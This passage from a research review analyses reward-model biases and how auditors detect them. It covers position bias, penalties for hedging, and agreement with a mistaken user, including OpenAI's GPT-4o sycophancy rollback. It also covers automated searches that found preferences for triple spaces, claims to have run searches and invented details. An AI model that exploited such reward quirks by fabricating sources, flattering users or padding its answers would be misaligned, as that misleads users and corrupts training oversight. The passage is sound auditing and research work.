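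These two attributes are good candidates for an answer key. Both already have double-rewritten pairs and human votes, and they are less well known than length, so an auditor is less likely to name them by guessing. However, an answer key has to describe one model, and the published rates are averages over four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data. Skywork-Llama-8B came out of a later training process and may not have inherited these preferences. Rerunning the existing pairs on it would take little effort, because the human votes are about the responses and remain valid for any reward model.

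The link to training data is plausible but incomplete. Besides examining the imbalances in the labels, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared how strongly each attribute correlated with human choices in 2,500 training examples and in the edited pairs. For jargon, the correlation was lower in the edited pairs. This fits the explanation that annotators choose answers with jargon because jargon tends to come with expertise, and that they like jargon less when an edit adds it without the expertise.

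That explanation works less well for length, vagueness and sycophancy. Their correlations with human choices were about the same in the training examples as in the edited pairs, and the paper identifies only structure and jargon as favoured in the training labels. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify faint patterns in the data, which is possible, but the evidence is correlational. Fine-tuning on examples that penalized vagueness reduced the preference for it, which shows that new data can change the preference but not that the old data caused it. A direct test would be to train the same reward model twice, once on the original data and once on a version with the imbalance removed.

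None of this affects whether jargon or vagueness belongs in a key, because an entry only has to record what the reward model does, not how it came to do it.

### Answer order

Position bias is a familiar problem in language models that compare two responses, because the order of the responses can change the verdict. A reward model scores one response at a time, so it cannot have the same form of this bias. Fein and colleagues looked for a related bias, in which an answer's score depends on where the prompt lists it among several options.

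In the multiple-choice version, the prompt lists options A to D and the response names one of them. The researchers placed the correct option in each of the four positions in turn and recorded how often the reward model gave it the highest score. They report the standard deviation of that accuracy over the four positions, which would be zero for a model that ignored order. In the other version, the prompt lists the options in an ordinary sentence, and the measure is the difference in accuracy between listing the correct answer first and listing it last. These are the results, in percentage points, for two of the four question sets, school mathematics and MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge):

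| Reward model | Multiple choice, mathematics | Multiple choice, MMLU | Sentence, mathematics | Sentence, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27.7 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 19.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.6 | 0.8 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 7.8 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 17.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 10.8 | 5.3 | 18.2 | 3.1 |

Fein and colleagues summarize the effect of answer position as deviations of 2 to 28%. Their detailed results cover a wider range, from 0.8 to 27.7 points for multiple choice over the four question sets, and from 0 to 37.2 points for options in a sentence. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models favoured the first over the last.

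The answer-order result is stronger evidence of a flaw than any result on length or formatting. The correct answer is known, the response has the same content in every position, and being listed first doesn't make an answer better. The experiment also needs no rewriter, so it avoids the side effects that complicate the other measurements.

The weakness is that the bias can be narrow. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the difference between first and last is 24.3 points on mathematics questions with the options in a sentence, 1.8 points on MMLU and not measurable on a third question set. An entry therefore has to specify the mathematics prompts and the sentence format. An auditor who uses only open-ended requests will never encounter the bias, because those prompts contain no list of options. Developers also rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions. Fein and colleagues argue that the bias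 still matters because a policy could learn it during training, though they did not train one to test this.

If a test includes this entry, some of the auditor's prompts should list options. Otherwise, a miss would only show that the auditor had the wrong prompts. It is a moderate concern that an auditor could guess this bias without detecting it. Position bias is well known in language models, although Fein and colleagues describe it as previously unstudied in reward models, and "favours the first option" is an easy guess.

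### Familiar writing style

Fein and colleagues also report that reward models favour the writing styles of particular language models. They suspected this because much of the text in preference data comes from a few families of language models, and a reward model might learn to reward the style most common among the chosen responses.

Their measure starts from how probable a response is under a given language model. For a language model m, let s_m be the logarithm of that probability divided by the response's length in bytes. A high s_m doesn't identify m's style, because plain, common phrasing is probable under every model. The researchers therefore subtract the typical value for the other models:

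Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other language models in the panel.

A positive Δs_m means the response is more typical of model m than of the other models. They calculated Δs_m for ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 4,800 responses to real users' prompts. They then took the rank correlation between Δs_m and each reward model's scores. If style made no difference, the correlations should be near zero.

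The average absolute correlation across the ten language models was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model, or about 1% of the variation in the ranking of scores. For individual language models, correlations reached roughly 0.2 to 0.4 in size, or 4 to 16% of the variation. The largest was +0.37, between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's scores and text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Skywork-Llama-8B had a correlation of +0.25 with the same language model and −0.21 with Llama-2-7B. The correlations remained after changes to the formula and to the panel, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the calculation.

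Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates rewards, but their detailed results make that hard to accept without more evidence. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest correlation with each of the five reward models, including +0.18 with DeBERTa. But DeBERTa's training data cannot have contained Qwen2.5's writing, because the reward model dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024. Familiarity with the base model doesn't explain the pattern either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had a correlation of −0.05 with the language model it was built from, and Skywork-Qwen-8B only +0.06 with its own.

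Quality is a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. Text that is especially probable under a fairly capable language model may be better text, and a reward model should give better text a higher score. The correlations with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the smallest language model in the panel, were all negative, which fits this explanation. The near-zero correlations with the larger Gemma-3-12B do not fit it. The measure also pools responses to different prompts, so it has the same problems that pooling caused for length. It could easily include the effects of length and formatting, since language models differ in both.

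A researcher could separate style from quality by rewriting the same answer in the styles of two language models, checking that people rate the versions equally, and comparing the reward model's scores. Without that experiment, a preference for familiar style should stay out of the answer key. If an auditor reports it anyway, the scorer should mark the finding as unconfirmed rather than wrong, because the correlations are real and nobody has ruled out the preference.

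## Confident tone and agreement with the user

Reward models can also favour responses that sound confident or agree with the user. These biases can do more harm than a preference for bold text because they can make a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. They are also easier to establish, since many of the tests use questions with known answers.

### Confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers with high confidence ratings. They took answers from RewardBench, added an instruction to rate one's confidence, and appended a random rating to each answer, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). They report results for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained directly on preference pairs, whose probabilities can serve as a reward. Both models consistently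 favoured the high-rated version of an answer over the low-rated version of the same answer, whether annotators had chosen or rejected that answer.

Only the result for rejected answers suggests a bias, because a high rating on a good answer may be accurate. Some rejected answers in RewardBench are merely worse than the alternative, so a few would deserve their high ratings, but that can't justify favouring rejected answers in general.

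The same researchers also tested how the bias affects a policy. They fine-tuned a reward model to favour high confidence ratings on chosen answers and low ones on rejected answers. They then trained Llama 3 8B once against the original reward model and once against the corrected one, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence rating. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the error was 0.548 after training against the original reward model and 0.399 with the corrected one. When the models answered without reasoning first, the corrected reward model led to a lower error on all six question sets. Only the reward model differed between the two runs, so this is good evidence that the original reward model's bias had made the policy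 overconfident.

The training prompts also affected the error. When the researchers trained against the original reward model on prompts that never asked for a rating, the error was lower on five of the six sets. This makes sense because training can't reinforce high ratings if the policy never outputs one.

Fein and colleagues tested newer models, using hedged wording instead of numbers. The standard they apply is the ordering already described, with r for the score:

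r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect).

The hedged answers begin "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", and the plain ones begin "The answer is". Using these fixed openings avoids the side effects of a rewriter. The questions came from school mathematics, MMLU, PlausibleQA (factual questions with believable wrong answers) and BigBench (mixed reasoning tasks).

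| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, range over the four sets (%) | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Correlation between favoured confidence label and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7–38.9 | 9.4 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7–10.0 | 27.1 | 0.350 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3–23.9 | 23.1 | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8–10.3 | 30.6 | 0.068 |
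| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6–62.6 | 22.6 | 0.271 |

The required ordering always places the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong one, but all five models usually scored the plain one higher. The only exception among the twenty combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged answer won 62.6% of the time.

The second column shows the more serious violation. Hedging the correct answer reduced how often it beat a plain wrong answer by an average of 22.6 percentage points across the five models. On school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Reasonable people can disagree about how much a needless hedge should lower a correct answer's score, but not that the score should stay above a wrong answer's.

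Skywork-Llama-8B penalized hedging in correct answers whether or not it had ranked the question correctly. Depending on the set, it scored the plain correct answer above its hedged version on 93–100% of the questions it had ranked correctly and on 87–100% of those it had ranked wrongly. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B favored the plain answer far more often on questions it had ranked correctly (84.6%) than on those it had ranked wrongly (23.5%). A penalty limited to correctly ranked questions might be defensible, since a hedge adds little where the reward model can identify the right answer.

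The last column comes from a separate test, closer to the one by Leng and colleagues. Fein and colleagues appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and recorded which label earned the highest score. They used words because some reward models scored particular numbers higher. They then correlated the highest-scoring label with whether the reward model had ranked that answer first without a label. The correlations ranged from 0.001 for DeBERTa to 0.350 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

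These correlations are hard to use as evidence of bias. Every labelled answer was correct, so a reward model that always favoured "high" would make no mistakes about the answers, but its favoured label would carry no information about its own reliability. A low correlation can also come from a model whose choice of label is close to random, and Fein and colleagues suspect something like this for DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B has the best correlation but also the second-largest penalty for hedging. An answer key that listed only "overconfidence" would not distinguish these two results.

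The penalty for hedging is one of the best-supported entries for Skywork-Llama-8B. Its main weakness is that the evidence comes from a single phrase. The model might be penalizing that particular opening, or the first person, rather than hedging in general, so an auditor building the key should repeat the test with other hedges ("probably", "as far as I can tell") and with hedges at the end of the answer.

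It is less clear that this bias reaches a policy on its own. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B for 600 steps, with four random seeds per setting. With the reward model unmodified, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy did not change. Adding a length penalty shortened the responses, but it also made the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Hedges add length, so the penalty may have given the policy a second reason to drop them. An audit that tested only the policy trained with the unmodified reward model would have missed a bias that is easy to find in the reward model itself.

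### Agreement with a mistaken user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, a kind of model outsiders rarely see. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The preference model scored three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The agreeing reply scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than the explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

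The 95% figure is weak evidence of a preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave no details, while the agreeing reply gave many. The agreeing replies also had an advantage because the researchers drew 4,096 samples for each and kept the one that another preference model scored highest, to imitate what a capable but sycophantic system might write. The 45% figure is better evidence because it compares more similar replies, although it still reflects polish as well as agreement.

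The preference model opposed sycophancy on the whole, but too weakly to remove it. Using it to pick the best of 32 replies from an ordinary assistant reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy the researchers measured. Some kinds increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, though the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In a harder test, the researchers sampled replies from a model prompted to be sycophantic and used the preference model to pick the best of 4,096. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal selector that always preferred truthful replies.

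Annotators may be part of the cause. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's public preference data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a model to predict the human choice from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was small, as no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Annotators also tended to prefer truthful responses.

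Results on the hardest misconceptions are difficult to interpret. Sharma and colleagues graded each misconception's difficulty by how likely Claude 2 rated it to be true. A preference model trained at the same company may have made the same mistakes. It would then favour the agreeing reply whatever the user believed, and its score would not distinguish this factual error from a preference for agreement.

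Fein and colleagues use a filter to distinguish deference to the user from failure to identify the correct answer. They first give the reward model each question without a user opinion and keep only those where the correct option gets the highest score. They then add "I think the answer is", followed by either a wrong option or the right one, and score the answers again. If the model now scores the user's wrong answer above the correct one, failure to identify the correct answer is a much less likely explanation. The filter also removes cases where deferring would be sensible, since a user's opinion is useful evidence when the model can't identify the correct answer without it.

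| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user (%) | Agrees with a correct user (%) | Agrees with a wrong user, school mathematics (%) | Agrees with a wrong user, PlausibleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 | 86.9 | 58.4 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 | 51.0 | 11.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 | 25.2 | 19.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 | 59.6 | 33.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 | 75.6 | 26.5 |

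The figures should be 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Agreement with a wrong user ranges from about 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

A preference for agreement can't explain the shortfalls in the second column. The reward model had answered these questions correctly unaided, and the user has now named the same answer, yet Skywork-Llama-8B no longer ranks it first about 11% of the time. Adding any sentence to the prompt may shift the scores enough to reorder close options, and some of the apparent agreement with wrong users may come from the same disturbance. Subtracting the shortfall from that apparent agreement leaves roughly 20 points for Skywork-Llama-8B, 24 for DeBERTa and 58 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. This probably corrects too little, because a preference for agreement would hide some of the disturbance when the user is right. A better control would add a neutral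 sentence, such as "I have been thinking about this question", and count how often the top answer changes.

The filter is also less effective for a poor reward model, because with four options, a model that guesses passes it on a quarter of the questions. DeBERTa performed close to chance in the mathematics experiment on length, so many of the answers it got right were probably lucky guesses, and its 63% is not proof that it is the most sycophantic of the five. The evidence is clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which almost never drops a correct answer that the user endorses but follows the user to a wrong answer more than half the time. Any ranking of the five models is also approximate, because they face different sets of questions after filtering.

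Four of the five reward models agree with a wrong user most often on school mathematics. The responses there state an answer without working, so a reward model would have to solve the problem to check them. It may pass the filter by a narrow margin that the user's opinion easily overturns. Changing the filter to require a minimum margin, rather than just first place, would test this explanation.

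For Skywork-Llama-8B, the key could include "scores a wrong answer above the correct one when the user suggests it, on school-mathematics questions it otherwise ranks correctly". The 51% figure is large enough to survive a fairly big correction for disturbance. The entry should not extend to flattery or agreement with opinions. The evidence there is thinner, because the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did. Finding "sycophancy" in an audit would not be impressive, since it is so easy to guess. An auditor who also reported that the effect is strong on mathematics and weak on PlausibleQA would show some knowledge of this particular model.

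An auditor can't infer a reward model's bias from a chatbot's behaviour either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 13 open checkpoints from five lineages, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference optimization to release. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint. Post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as training on preferences, so a chatbot may have learned to give in without a reward model. Sharma and colleagues' observation that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning began also suggests this.

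### Production reward models

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it was too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see the problem. It changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) that night and on Monday started a full rollback, which took about a day.

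OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

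For example, suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and the feedback signal scores it two points above. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for the feedback signal, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed. If OpenAI's explanation is right, an audit of the primary reward model alone would have found nothing wrong. The auditor would have needed to score responses with the whole weighted combination.

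OpenAI's offline evaluations and A/B tests did not reveal the problem. The update did well in the offline evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who received the update in A/B tests also seemed to like it. But the A/B tests relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the reward, and a model will tend to do well on a test that shares a bias with its training signal. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later said that this was the wrong decision.

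OpenAI describes the process openly but gives little evidence about the reward, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. It publishes no scores for agreeable and candid answers, no weights, and no results from a training run without the feedback signal. Its 2026 account of the goblin metaphors did include a comparison of rewards.

Public evidence about production reward models is much weaker than the evidence about open ones. Anyone can download Skywork-Llama-8B, rerun the hedging test with a different phrase and check whether the result holds. Sharma and colleagues did measure a production model directly, but they worked at Anthropic, the model dates from 2023, and outsiders can't submit a new pair of responses to it. Outsiders can query the commercial language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested as judges. Those models strongly favoured sycophantic answers, but nothing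 shows that the reward models used to train them behave the same way.

For now, an answer key built from public evidence can only describe an open-weight model. A developer could easily build an answer key for its own reward model, because the hedging and agreement tests use fixed templates and questions with known answers. The developer would need to run the tests on the combined reward as well as on each signal separately.

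## Behavioural audits that search for biases from scores alone

The measurements so far began with an attribute that someone already suspected, such as length or hedging. A behavioural audit can also search for biases that nobody has named, using only prompts, responses and scores. Wang and colleagues built such a search and ran it on Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues measured the hedging penalty and the preference for agreement in the same reward model, so the search's findings can be compared with theirs.

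### How the search works

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand, including Python debugging, dream interpretation and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, one language model invented concrete situations and another wrote several prompts for each situation. The researchers kept the topics narrow because a reward model may have a preference on only one kind of prompt. They used synthetic prompts because they had trouble extracting clean, coherent topics from public chat logs, and they acknowledge that real users may ask different things.

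Six open language models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model, the proposer, read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and suggested attributes that might explain the order. Its instructions did not mention reward-model biases. The researchers also reversed the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in its group, so that scores of 5, 3 and 1 became 0, 2 and 4. They then asked the proposer what was more common in the low-scoring answers, which were the ones the reward model had originally scored highest. The reversal steers the proposer towards undesirable attributes, since a low score normally marks a bad answer.

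This step produced roughly 250 suggestions. A language model grouped the ones that meant the same thing and kept 64 of them.

The search then refined the list over five rounds. In each round, a rewriter added every candidate attribute to responses from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts. The program calculated R(A), the average rise in reward, and J(A), the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the version with the attribute. It dropped up to 40% of the candidates for having the lowest R(A) and up to 30% for having the highest J(A).

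From the rest, it kept the 16 candidates closest to the Pareto frontier (10 in the last round). A candidate is on the frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose A has a reward effect of 1.0 and a judge win rate of 0.4, B has 0.5 and 0.1, and C has 0.4 and 0.3. A is on the frontier because it has the largest reward effect, and B is on it because it has the lowest win rate. C is not on the frontier because B has both a larger reward effect and a lower win rate.

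Between rounds, a language model read each survivor along with its history and proposed four variations, which Wang and colleagues call mutations. The survivors then competed again alongside the variations. Each run started with 64 candidates per topic and added 64 variations in each of four rounds, for a total of 320 candidates per topic.

The researchers validated the ten remaining candidates on held-out prompts, using rewriters from three companies. A candidate passed if its pooled results showed an R(A) above 0 and a J(A) below 0.5, both statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction. This correction multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested, because testing more candidates makes it more likely that some pass by luck. Usually zero to five candidates passed per topic. The researchers then removed duplicates by hand, along with any candidates they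 did not think people would find undesirable.

### The 17 candidates

Seven of the 20 topics produced at least one candidate:

| Topic of the prompts | Attributes that passed validation |
|---|---|
| Python debugging | A "Notes" section in each docstring; ending with "Hope this helps!" |
| Plausible but made-up events | A claim to have run a search; a quotation from a named official or agency with no citation |
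| The model's own consciousness | Short definitions in brackets; a claim to learn continuously; terms from cognitive psychology |
| Opinions on politics | An opening that promises objectivity "as an AI"; triple spaces between words; a "What would change my view" sentence |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism; a suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed; encouragement to gather evidence |
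| Help with unethical behaviour | A checklist for reporting the behaviour; a description of mistakes that get people caught |
| Ideas for TikTok videos | A silent or natural-sound version of each idea; long paragraphs in place of short lines |

Wang and colleagues then measured all 17 on a test set that the search had not used, and 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. This test was stricter than validation. It required evidence from at least two of the three rewriters, so the researchers took the second-smallest of the three p-values, doubled it and multiplied by 17. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3 give 0.0002 × 2 × 17 = 0.0068, which passes the threshold of 0.01 even though the third rewriter's result is not significant.

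The other seven may still be real, because a weak bias could pass the looser test and fail the stricter one. But an auditor who stopped at validation would have reported 70% more biases than one who waited for the test set.

Some of the descriptions may also be too specific. Wang and colleagues print three sample pairs for the attribute "describes common mistakes or oversights that lead to discovery of the activity", and in all three the original answer is a refusal, such as "I can't help with this." The rewriter was told to keep the length roughly the same, but adding any sentence to a five-word refusal makes it several times longer. The reward model may score a bare refusal below a refusal followed by any other text. Most of the printed pairs for the unsourced quotation and the mental health suggestion have the same problem. A control that added a neutral sentence of similar length would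 distinguish this from a preference for the attribute itself.

### Triple spaces and invented details

The preference for triple spaces is free of this problem, because the words stay the same. It is also the finding that most surprised Wang and colleagues. The search reached it in four stages:

| Stage | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
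| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of each single space | +0.41 | 0.03 |

One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the proposer suggested typos as an attribute. The reward model gave lower scores to typos and repeated words, so a search that kept only the attributes with the highest R(A) would probably have abandoned this line. Selection near the Pareto frontier kept it because the judge never preferred the version with repeated words, which gave that attribute a J(A) of 0, the lowest possible value. After two more rounds of variations, the search had moved from errors in the words to errors in the spacing, which the reward model favoured.

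Each round used a different batch of prompts and a single rewriter, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 does not show that triple spaces generally have a weaker effect than extra spaces. Wang and colleagues later measured triple spacing 240 times on each of the 20 topics. The reward model favoured it on most, but not all, of the topics that call for conversational prose.

None of the sampled answers that the researchers checked contained triple spaces or any of four other candidates, including "Hope this helps!". A method that only looks for correlations between attributes and scores in ordinary responses therefore could not have found any of these five.

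Wang and colleagues found the bias towards invented details by following up on the unsourced quotation, which the search had reported. They suspected a broader preference behind it and, before seeing the test results, wrote their own attribute, which asked for specific and subtly false details about the made-up event. This attribute has the R(A) of 2.52 and J(A) of 0.156 given earlier, with a margin of error of 0.51 on R(A). For this test, they told the rewriter not to change whether the answer refused the request, which makes the result more convincing than the one for the quotation, although a rewriter can ignore such an instruction.

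### Which findings were already known

Wang and colleagues write that their method can "recover known biases and surface novel ones". The evidence that it finds novel biases is good, since triple spacing had no obvious precedent and would be hard to guess. The evidence that it recovers known ones is weaker, because although their results for bold text, lists and other formatting were consistent with earlier work, they chose those attributes themselves. That check therefore validated the measurement but not the search. Invented details overlap most clearly with earlier research, which had found that RLHF can make language models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. Even here, the search found two special cases (the quotation and the claim to have run a search), and people supplied the general description.

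None of the 17 candidates matches any of three biases that Fein and colleagues measured: the penalty for hedging a correct answer, the preference for a wrong answer that the user suggests, and the preference for options listed first. The closest candidate, praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, is related to sycophancy. The 20 topics included school mathematics and users with a firm misconception, but neither produced a candidate that survived. How-to guides also produced none, although Wang and colleagues' own check had found a strong preference for lists there.

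This was not a fair test of rediscovery, because nobody designed the prompts with those biases in mind. The mathematics prompts, for instance, asked for solutions and did not offer a list of options. The search's definition of a bias also explains some of the absences. It keeps an attribute only if the reward model favours it and the judge does not, so it cannot find a preference that points in the right direction but is far too strong. Skywork-Llama-8B, for example, penalises needless hedging so heavily that it scores a hedged correct answer below a wrong one. A sensible judge would also prefer a plain correct answer to a needlessly hedged one, so a test that compares only the directions of the two preferences will miss this flaw. The search probably misses the preference for lists in how-to guides for the same reason, though it may be right to leave that one out.

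An auditor could extend the search to such cases by comparing effect sizes, for example by checking whether adding the attribute to a wrong answer makes it score higher than a correct one. This would require prompts with known answers.

### Does refining the candidates help?

Refinement makes the search more complicated, so Wang and colleagues compared it with proposing more candidates at the start. They tested three versions, each with 320 candidates per topic. The deepest used five rounds with four variations per survivor, the middle one used three rounds with eight variations per survivor, and the flat version proposed all 320 at once and selected from them.

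To compare the results, they needed a score that rewards strong biases but does not count the same one several times under different names. They sorted the validated attributes from the highest R(A) to the lowest and calculated

total = sum over attributes of R(A) × (1 − s),

where s is the attribute's greatest similarity to any attribute above it in the list, as measured by a text-embedding model. If three attributes have strengths of 2, 1.5 and 1, the second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has a similarity of at most 0.2 to either, the total is 2 + 0.15 + 0.8 = 2.95. The second attribute adds little because it is nearly a paraphrase of the first.

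The five-round version did best, followed by the three-round version and then the flat one. Each version ran only once, and only six topics produced any validated attributes, so Wang and colleagues rightly say that firm conclusions would need more runs. The history of the triple-spacing bias is a better argument for refinement, because that finding depended on two intermediate steps, although it doesn't show how often this happens.

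### What the search can miss

Recall, the share of real biases that an audit finds, is difficult to measure for a natural reward model because nobody has a complete list of its biases. Wang and colleagues therefore injected artificial ones. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure", Markdown headings, and lists. Whenever a response had the attribute, they added a fixed amount to its reward. They used the same reward model in place of the judge, but subtracted that amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to both scores to represent other attributes that affect a reward, and checked whether the proposer suggested the right attribute.

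The proposer often suggested the filler opening even when the noise was much larger than the injected bias. Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not propose only attributes that separate high scores from low ones. This is useful in a search, since later steps can discard the bad suggestions. But a suggestion is therefore not evidence that the proposer detected anything in the scores. Filler openings, headings and lists are conspicuous features of chatbot text, and a language model might name them without seeing any scores.

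The frequency of the attribute made much more difference. The proposer succeeded most often when a fair number of the sampled responses had the attribute and a fair number lacked it, and less often when nearly all or nearly none had it. The arithmetic of sampling explains much of this. If a share p of responses has the attribute, the chance that a group of k responses contains both kinds is

1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

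A group of responses is informative about an attribute only if some of them have it and others don't. With eight responses, the chance of this is 99% when half of all responses have the attribute, 34% when 5% have it and 8% when 1% have it. Searching many prompts improves the odds for rare attributes, but one informative group among dozens is easy to overlook.

Each point in this experiment comes from only ten trials, so the curve is rough. The experiment also tests only the proposer, not the rounds of refinement, which are the pipeline's main way of reaching rare attributes. Wang and colleagues argue from it that they have probably not missed any "obvious and pervasive biases". That seems too strong, because results on three easily named formatting attributes are weak evidence about attributes that are hard to describe. The findings also do not include the hedging penalty, a large bias in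 the same model.

The choice of sampled models matters for the same reason. Five of the six had no more than 9 billion parameters, so the sample would miss a habit found only in the writing of much stronger models. An auditor who wants to know what a particular policy might learn should include that policy's own responses.

### Explaining one pair at a time

In earlier behavioural methods, researchers chose which attributes to test instead of searching for them. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed list of 15, including correctness, clarity, assertiveness, harmlessness and verbosity. A reward model ranked a pair of responses, and for each attribute GPT-4o rewrote the winner to be worse and the loser to be better. The preference flip rate measured how often a rewrite reversed the ranking.

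They tested three small reward models from the OpenAssistant project, including the DeBERTa model in Fein and colleagues' experiments. On a dataset about harmful requests, the DeBERTa model was most sensitive to harmlessness, sensitivity, neutrality and whether the response avoided answering. It was also the only one of the three trained on that dataset. The method therefore recovered a difference known from the training history, which is decent evidence that it measures something real.

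A flip rate is hard to interpret as a measure of bias, however, because it depends on how far apart the two responses were to begin with, and because a reward model should change its ranking when a response becomes less correct. The individual examples were more interesting. In an example about betting on dog fights, the DeBERTa model gave a refusal a higher score after a rewrite made it disrespectful to the user. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespect in two reward models with 8 billion parameters. These examples are useful leads, but the method can only find biases involving its 15 attributes, which do not include triple spacing.

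*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed list with a trained language model. This explainer reads a prompt and two responses, is told which one the reward model scored higher, and describes what might have caused the difference. It first learns from about 4,800 explanations written by GPT-4o, then generates several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs. The researchers test each explanation by having a rewriter add the described behaviour to the lower-scored response, which should raise its score, and remove it from the higher-scored response, which should lower its score. Further training favours the explanations that pass both tests.

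The feedback from the reward model helps. On FsfairX, the share of a 4-billion-parameter explainer's explanations that passed both tests rose from 32% after the first stage of training to 48% after the second. GPT-4o, explaining the same reward model without this training, reached 36%. On a small Skywork model, the trained explainer's share rose from 27% to 41%, and GPT-4o reached 35%.

More than half of the explanations still failed, even though any change in the right direction counted, however small. If rewriting moved scores up or down at random, about 25% of explanations would pass both tests by chance. A version of Jiang and colleagues' method scored between 19% and 23%, no better than chance, although they designed it to measure flips, not to explain single pairs. He and colleagues also compare each rewrite with the unedited response, so side effects of rewriting can affect the result.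 Requiring success in both directions partly protects against this, because a rewriter that always lowers the score would pass the removal test but fail the addition test.

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, an older reward model. They kept explanations that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with human preference. A language model then merged and filtered these into six mechanisms:

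- padding an answer without adding substance;
- polished, technical or prestigious wording;
- repeating the user's own context back to them;
- extending the answer to neighbouring topics;
- firmer or more urgent wording, such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect";
- precise statements of uncertainty that make an answer look well calibrated.

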